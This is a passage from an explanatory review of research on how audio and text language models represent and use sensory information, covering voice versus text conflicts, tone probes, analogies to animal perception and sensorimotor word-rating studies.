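Banerjee and colleagues used Qwen2-Audio for their internal analysis. A linear probe identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from the encoder's thirteenth layer onwards, and the projector preserved this information. The language model therefore receives the speaker's gender in an easily readable form.

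For prompts that contain a conflicting claim, attribution patching gave the text a contribution of 3.29 and the audio 0.18, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The same audio is enough to determine the answer when the prompt contains no claim, so the ratio doesn't describe how the model weighs text and sound in general.

The experimenters tried to strengthen the audio by multiplying its vectors. At factors of up to 3, the model still followed the text, and at a factor of 5, its accuracy on a control task fell from 100% to 10%. Back-patching, which copies audio vectors from later layers into earlier ones, had almost no effect. But it also failed when they repeated it on the task for which other researchers had developed it, so we can learn little from its failure here about how the model handles tone.

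They then used attention knockout to stop parts of the prompt from attending to the false claim. The table shows how often the model's answers on a multiple-choice test matched the voice.

| Positions cut off from the claim | Emotion | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.7% |
| The answer position | 0% | 8.3% |
| All positions after the claim | 53.3% | 71.7% |

Cutting the direct path from the claim to the answer changed almost nothing, because the claim still reached the answer position through the question and the answer options. Cutting the paths from the claim to all later positions, which is nearly the same as deleting the claim, brought accuracy on emotion close to the 54.1% that the model reached from the voice alone.

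In another test, the model described the speaker in its own words. Banerjee and colleagues stopped every generated token from attending to the claim in the middle layers only (10 to 21). The share of descriptions that repeated the false claim fell from 1.00 to 0.38 for emotion and 0.43 for gender. About half of the descriptions now gave the emotion or gender that matched the voice. Blocking attention to the claim in the late layers instead did not have this effect.

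The model's accuracy rose slightly on prompts where the claim was true, so the edit didn't simply damage the model. There were few test items, though, and the 95% interval for the 0.38 figure runs from 0.21 to 0.57. The block would also cut off a correct and useful claim when the recording is unclear.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the intervention works only when the model answers freely, and warn that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss it. But the table shows a large effect in multiple choice too, when they blocked enough positions. The two tests blocked different positions and layers, so comparing them can't show how much the answer format matters.

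### Models that follow the voice

Koduru and colleagues tested for speaking style using recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven ways, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering, so a probe couldn't identify the style from the words. They also tested each probe on a speaker it had not been trained on. Linear probes on the later layers of the encoder identified the style with 82–85% accuracy in all four models, compared with 14% for guessing. Even Whisper, which OpenAI trained only to transcribe and translate speech, reached 83%.

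The differences appeared when three of the models described the speaker's tone in words. The last column compares how closely a model's descriptions depended on the sentence and on the speaking style. If I is the normalised mutual information between the described tone t and either the sentence x or the style e, the score is

I(t, x) / (I(t, x) + I(t, e))

A score near 100% means that the description depends almost entirely on the sentence.

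| Model | Style readable in the last layer | Style described correctly | Dependence on the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 78–80% | 19.7% | 97.7% |
| Chroma | About 60% | 22.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | About 74% | 53.7% | 27.2% |

Qwen2.5-Omni uses the voice. It identified 94% of whispered recordings, while Qwen2-Audio identified 1%. When actors said "Go to hell!" in the seven styles, Chroma described the tone as angry every time, even when the speaker was laughing.

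The models rank differently by probe score than by how much they use style. A probe reads style most easily from the last layer of Qwen2-Audio, which hardly uses it, and less easily from Qwen2.5-Omni, which does use it.

The dependence scores are biased upward for every model because the recordings contain many different sentences but only seven styles. Koduru and colleagues grouped the sentences into seven clusters to correct for this, and the gap between the two Qwen models remained.

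They attribute the gap to training. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Omni to produce speech as well as text, so its training favored retaining information about how people sound. The two models have similar encoders, which makes the comparison useful, but their projectors and other details differ. Chroma also generates speech but still relies mainly on the words, so training a model to speak doesn't seem to be enough.

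### Choosing a reply that fits the tone

Naming a speaker's tone when asked is easier than taking it into account in conversation. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested models' ability to take tone into account.

The experimenters synthesised each user message in two tones, such as anger and sadness, keeping the words the same, and wrote a fitting reply for each tone. A model received one recording and had to choose between the two replies, so guessing would score 50%.

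None of the eleven models did much better than that. Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.2%, or 65.3% when prompted to pay attention to emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni, which follows the voice when asked to describe the tone, scored 50.0%. Human listeners ranged from 62% to 100%, so some items were hard for people too.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.3% when it received both recordings and had to match them to the two replies, up from 55.2% with one recording. The extra information in a second recording is not nearly enough to explain this rise. If each recording gave the model an unbiased but noisy estimate of the tone, the standard formula for such comparisons would predict only about 57%. The model may instead tend to choose the same reply whatever the tone. With one recording at a time, that tendency would make it right for one and wrong for the other, but it can't determine the answer when the model has to match each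 reply to a different recording.

Miller and colleagues also checked the two steps separately, by asking the models to name the emotion in the recording and to choose a reply when the prompt stated the emotion in writing. In some cases a model passed both checks but still chose the wrong reply when working from the recording, so it could do each step but didn't combine them.

Longer conversations were harder still. The right reply in these depended on when and why the user had become frustrated. Without hints, all eleven models scored between 47.3% and 52.9% from a single recording, while human listeners scored between 88% and 92%.

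## How far the comparison with sensory systems holds

An encoder for sound or images has an obvious counterpart in an ear or an eye. Some researchers also use sensory terms for models that receive only text. Gurnee and colleagues note that people often describe a language model's early layers as "detokenizing" the input, and suggest that "perception" is more evocative, because much of the computation in those layers serves to sense the text.

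The main evidence offered for the comparison is that features in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble two kinds of neurons. Place cells are found in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, and each fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. As a rat runs along a track, one place cell after another becomes active, and the ten features that respond to the character count become active in turn along a line of text. Boundary cells fire when the animal is at a certain distance from a wall, and other features in the model respond at a certain number of characters before the end of the line. The count features also respond to wider ranges at higher counts, just as biological brains represent large numbers less precisely than small ones.

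Li and colleagues make a different comparison, between the mark that some models put on their own messages and the signals that animals use to discount their own movements and sounds. They offer their diagram of the human case only as an aid to understanding. Gurnee and colleagues are also cautious, writing that "the analogies are not perfect".

### A tick's world and a model's

In the early twentieth century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as an organism perceives it and acts on it. His best-known example is the tick, which is blind and deaf. It waits on a blade of grass until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, and then drops. It senses by warmth that it has landed on an animal and finds a patch of bare skin by touch. Most of what a person would notice in the same meadow is not part of the tick's Umwelt.

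Zimmerman and colleagues similarly distinguish the world that everyone shares from a language model's private world, with tokens connecting the two. A text-only model receives symbols in a certain order, and everything else has to reach it as a description. They see no obvious limit on how good such a description could be.

Uexküll's concept of an Umwelt includes action as well as perception, so a list of input channels covers only half of it. Each cue matters to the tick because it triggers a movement that determines what the tick senses next. A chat model's only action is to produce tokens, which then become part of its input. The tick's cues also matter because it needs blood, whereas training shaped a model's responses largely by how well they predicted text. Anyone who speaks of a model's Umwelt should therefore say whether they mean more than a list of inputs.

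### Neurons and directions

A place cell is a neuron whose firing an electrode can record, whereas the count features are directions that an algorithm found in the model's vectors. That algorithm penalises activity, which favours features that are each active over a short stretch of a curve, so part of the resemblance to place cells may come from the method. Dictionaries of different sizes gave similar ranges, but all of them were sparse, so their agreement does not rule this out.

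Comparing whole populations is fairer. Neuroscientists also describe the joint activity of many neurons as a curve or surface. The model's curve doesn't depend on the dictionary, because Gurnee and colleagues computed it from average vectors. The probes they trained on labels to detect individual counts also had wider ranges at higher counts.

However, the comparison with place cells is an odd argument for calling the early layers perception, because the hippocampus is many steps from the sense organs and combines what an animal sees and smells with signals about its own movement. If the parallel holds, the model's counting is more like navigation than seeing.

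### The argument from efficient coding

Two systems can develop similar representations because they face the same constraints. Brains have a limited number of neurons and models have a limited number of dimensions, and both have to distinguish many values despite noise. In the simulation by Gurnee and colleagues, which used no text or biological data, attraction between neighbouring points and repulsion between all others were enough to produce the model's rippled curve.

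With three dimensions instead of six, the points settle into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Other researchers found the same shape in representations of colours ordered by hue, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century. We would expect the ripples in any system that packs many ordered values into few dimensions, so they are not evidence that a rat and a language model work out their position in the same way.

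The known mechanisms differ. A rat running in the dark has to keep updating its estimate of where it is, whereas the model's attention heads can estimate the count from scratch at each token, because they attend to the earlier tokens every time.

The simulation doesn't explain why the ranges widen, because every point in it has a neighbourhood of the same size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line serves as an anchor. Accumulated error might also contribute. If the model added up token lengths with an independent error of one character per token, the typical error would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, from 2 characters after 4 tokens to 4 characters after 16. In animals that judge numbers of objects, however, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number, so it would quadruple between 4 objects and 16. Measuring how fast the model's ranges widen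 would test whether the resemblance to animal judgement is more than superficial.

Gurnee and colleagues also compare the strings that disturb the count, such as @@, with visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. They don't claim a direct analogy, but suggest that the model and the visual system both apply a learned expectation where it doesn't belong. This is plausible, but it also describes many other mistakes that learning systems make in misleading contexts.

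### Marking one's own signals

When an animal acts, its motor system can send a copy of the command to its sensory areas, which then treat the resulting sensation differently from one with an outside cause. Biologists call this copy a corollary discharge. A singing cricket uses it to suppress its response to its own chirps, and something similar helps explain why people can't tickle themselves. According to Li and colleagues, nearly all animals have such a signal, but few recognise themselves in a mirror. Researchers have reported mirror self-recognition in chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and magpies.

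The two abilities appear in the same order in the language models that Li and colleagues tested. More models marked their own messages than could say which message was theirs, and none could say which was theirs without the mark.

The signals have different origins, though. A corollary discharge is a copy of the command that produces the chirp, so a silent cricket that hears a recording of the same chirp doesn't generate one. The model's mark comes from the chat template, which labels text as the model's even when someone else wrote it. Li and colleagues chose this definition because a deployed model's context is its record of what it wrote.

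The effects may differ too. In the models that recognise their own messages, changing one ordinary word before a text shifted the next-token predictions a median of 8% as much as changing the text's author from the user to the assistant did. In models without the mark, the figure was 81%. The role clearly matters a lot in the first group, but the measurement doesn't show that these models respond less to their own text, as the cricket does to its own song.

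Llama 3.1 70B apparently checked words inserted into its answer against the topic it had chosen. This is a closer match to sensory systems, because an animal also compares a sensation with the one its own movement should cause.

### Where a text model differs from an animal

Adding a camera, a microphone or tools removes some of the differences between a text model and an animal, but not all of them.

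| | Animal | Model with text only | With a camera or microphone | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion of physical energy | In receptor cells | None | In a sensor outside the network | Only if the tool has a sensor |
| Noise in the input | Always | None | From the sensor and from compression | Results can be wrong, but arrive exactly |
| Access to earlier input | Through memory | Complete within the context window | The same, though images fill the window sooner | The same |
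| Exploration | Moves its eyes, head and body | None within a single pass | None unless something moves the sensor | Can request new input between passes |

The lack of noise matters because many theories treat perception as inference from unreliable signals, whereas a text model doesn't have to infer which tokens it received. The tokens determine the character count exactly, so the errors in Claude 3.5 Haiku's count arise inside the network. A text model still has to deal with uncertainty about the world, since the text may be false or ambiguous.

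Access to earlier input is perhaps the biggest difference between a language model and an animal. Once a sound has faded, a listener has only a memory of it. Li and colleagues describe the context as a short-term memory that keeps every turn word for word and is read again by the model at every step. The same is true of a model with a camera, because later tokens can draw on a photograph's vectors for as long as the photograph stays in the context.

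The psychologist James J. Gibson regarded perceiving and acting as inseparable, since an animal turns its head to see what is behind it. A model can't do anything comparable within a single pass, because its attention heads select from input that is already fixed. A model with tools can do so over several passes. For example, if it can crop the original photograph, it may recover small print that was lost when a service shrank the picture.

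### Colour and pitch learned from text

People describe what they see and hear, so text contains a good deal of information about the senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of sensory stimuli are and compared the answers with human judgments from six datasets. The two correlated significantly in all six.

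They also reproduced two well-known structures, the colour wheel and the pitch spiral. On the colour wheel, violet lies next to red although their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. On the pitch spiral, notes an octave apart are close together because people hear them as similar. A model might have learned both structures from textbooks as well as from everyday descriptions. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because Marjieh and colleagues present their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains.

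Researchers disagree about what such results mean. *Language writ large* says that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, which connects people's words to things in the world. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats the role of grounding in human meaning as an open question. It argues that if the representations of grounded and ungrounded systems don't measurably differ, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters to the questions at hand.

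### Rating words by sense and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such differences by comparing models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings from thousands of people. Seven of the scales didn't involve a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience the word's meaning through a sense, such as smell or touch, and five covered actions with a body part, such as the hand or foot.

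They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely two people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
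| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The decline from left to right is probably real. The human comparison used 22,730 pairs of people for each general scale, but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each kind of movement. Having fewer pairs makes a shortfall harder to detect, yet shortfalls appeared more often for the senses and movements.

Xu and colleagues also compared how the words relate to one another. If x and y are the ratings of two words on the scales of one group, the distance between the words is

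d(x, y) = √(Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

"Pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both have a distinctive smell. The study calculated the distances between all pairs of words, once from a model's ratings and once from a person's, and correlated the two sets. For the OpenAI models, agreement was highest on the general scales, slightly lower for the senses and much lower for movements. For the Google models, agreement was about equally low for the senses and movements.

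Their second claim is that training on images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales that correlate with vision in people's ratings. How strongly a scale correlates with vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement across the scales for that pair, and 26% for Gemini and PaLM 2. But the models in each pair also differ in other ways that the companies have not disclosed. Xu and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V3, a newer model that performed about as well as GPT-4, in support of their overall conclusion. But DeepSeek-V3 accepts only text, so its result weakens the case that images made the difference.

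Another problem is that people rated their own experience, while the models estimated other people's. When asked how strongly it experiences a word through a sense, a model replied that it had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked how strongly "human beings" experience it. Also, because the models' ratings are outputs, a poor rating doesn't show that the information is missing from the internal vectors.

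In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise a more general difficulty. Models can learn from text which adjectives people associate with which colours. If language already contains so much sensory information, it is hard to separate what people know through language from what they know through their senses. Ciaccio and Rinaldi suggest testing models trained on sounds or smells to find out whether each sense adds something of its own.

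### What a few thousand ratings can change

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on another 1,572. Agreement with people, measured by the same kind of comparison between distances, rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised agreement on the English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but agreement on movements also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

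The training data contained only a few thousand ratings and none for the test words, so the model must already have had much of the relevant information. The training taught it to turn that information into ratings like those people give. A low score before such training is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks sensory knowledge. The improvement also depended on the format of the training, since the model's ratings hardly improved when Wu and colleagues trained it on the same kind of knowledge as questions and answers.

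The untrained model did worst on the vision scale, where its ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, so experience with pictures evidently doesn't guarantee good ratings of how visual a word's meaning is.

### Asking a text model to see or hear

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, studied internal vectors instead of ratings. They gave captions of pictures and sounds to Qwen3 models, which accept only text, and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. They compared the models' vectors with those of two encoders given the actual pictures or recordings: DINOv2, trained only on images, and BEATs, trained only on sounds.

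Vectors from different networks can't be compared entry by entry, so Wang and colleagues compared neighbours. If N(i) is the set of the k captions whose vectors are most similar to that of caption i, and N′(i) is the corresponding set for the pictures, the score over n items is

A = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

If k is 10 and three of a caption's ten nearest neighbours match those of its picture, that caption contributes 0.3.

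In the largest model, the instruction to see made the vectors more similar to DINOv2's and less similar to those of BEATs, and the instruction to hear had the opposite effect. This happened only when the model wrote a 128-token continuation and the experimenters averaged the vectors over it. When the model only processed the prompt, either instruction made the match worse.

One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a rice dish. Without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in Korea. When asked to see it, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the neighbours were other foods.

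Two controls show that the content of the description matters. Removing the sensory words from the generated text reduced the match significantly. Adding ten random visual words to the captions also reduced it, so the details have to fit the scene.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model continue as if it had visual evidence. A simpler explanation is that the model writes down what it has learned about how such things look, and this description becomes part of its input. In either case, the model has received no new information about the particular picture. The details it gives are plausible guesses, much like those a model gives when asked about a picture that nobody attached.

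Such guesses can still be of some use. Qwen3-14B used captions written by another model to answer 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures. Its score rose from 64.78 to 67.14 when it was prompted to imagine seeing the scene. Its performance on calculation and translation, where imagining the scene shouldn't help, did not improve.

### The question of experience

None of these experiments measures whether a model has experiences. Li and colleagues leave the question aside because there is no accepted way to test for subjective experience from the outside. Their measure of a "functional self" requires only that a model treat its own messages differently from other messages.

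Xu and colleagues note that studies have found people born with little or no sight can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. These people's judgments about colours don't show that they have seen any, so a language model's judgments can't show that it has either. Poor judgments also wouldn't prove that a system has no experience, since an animal that can't rate words may still see and hear.
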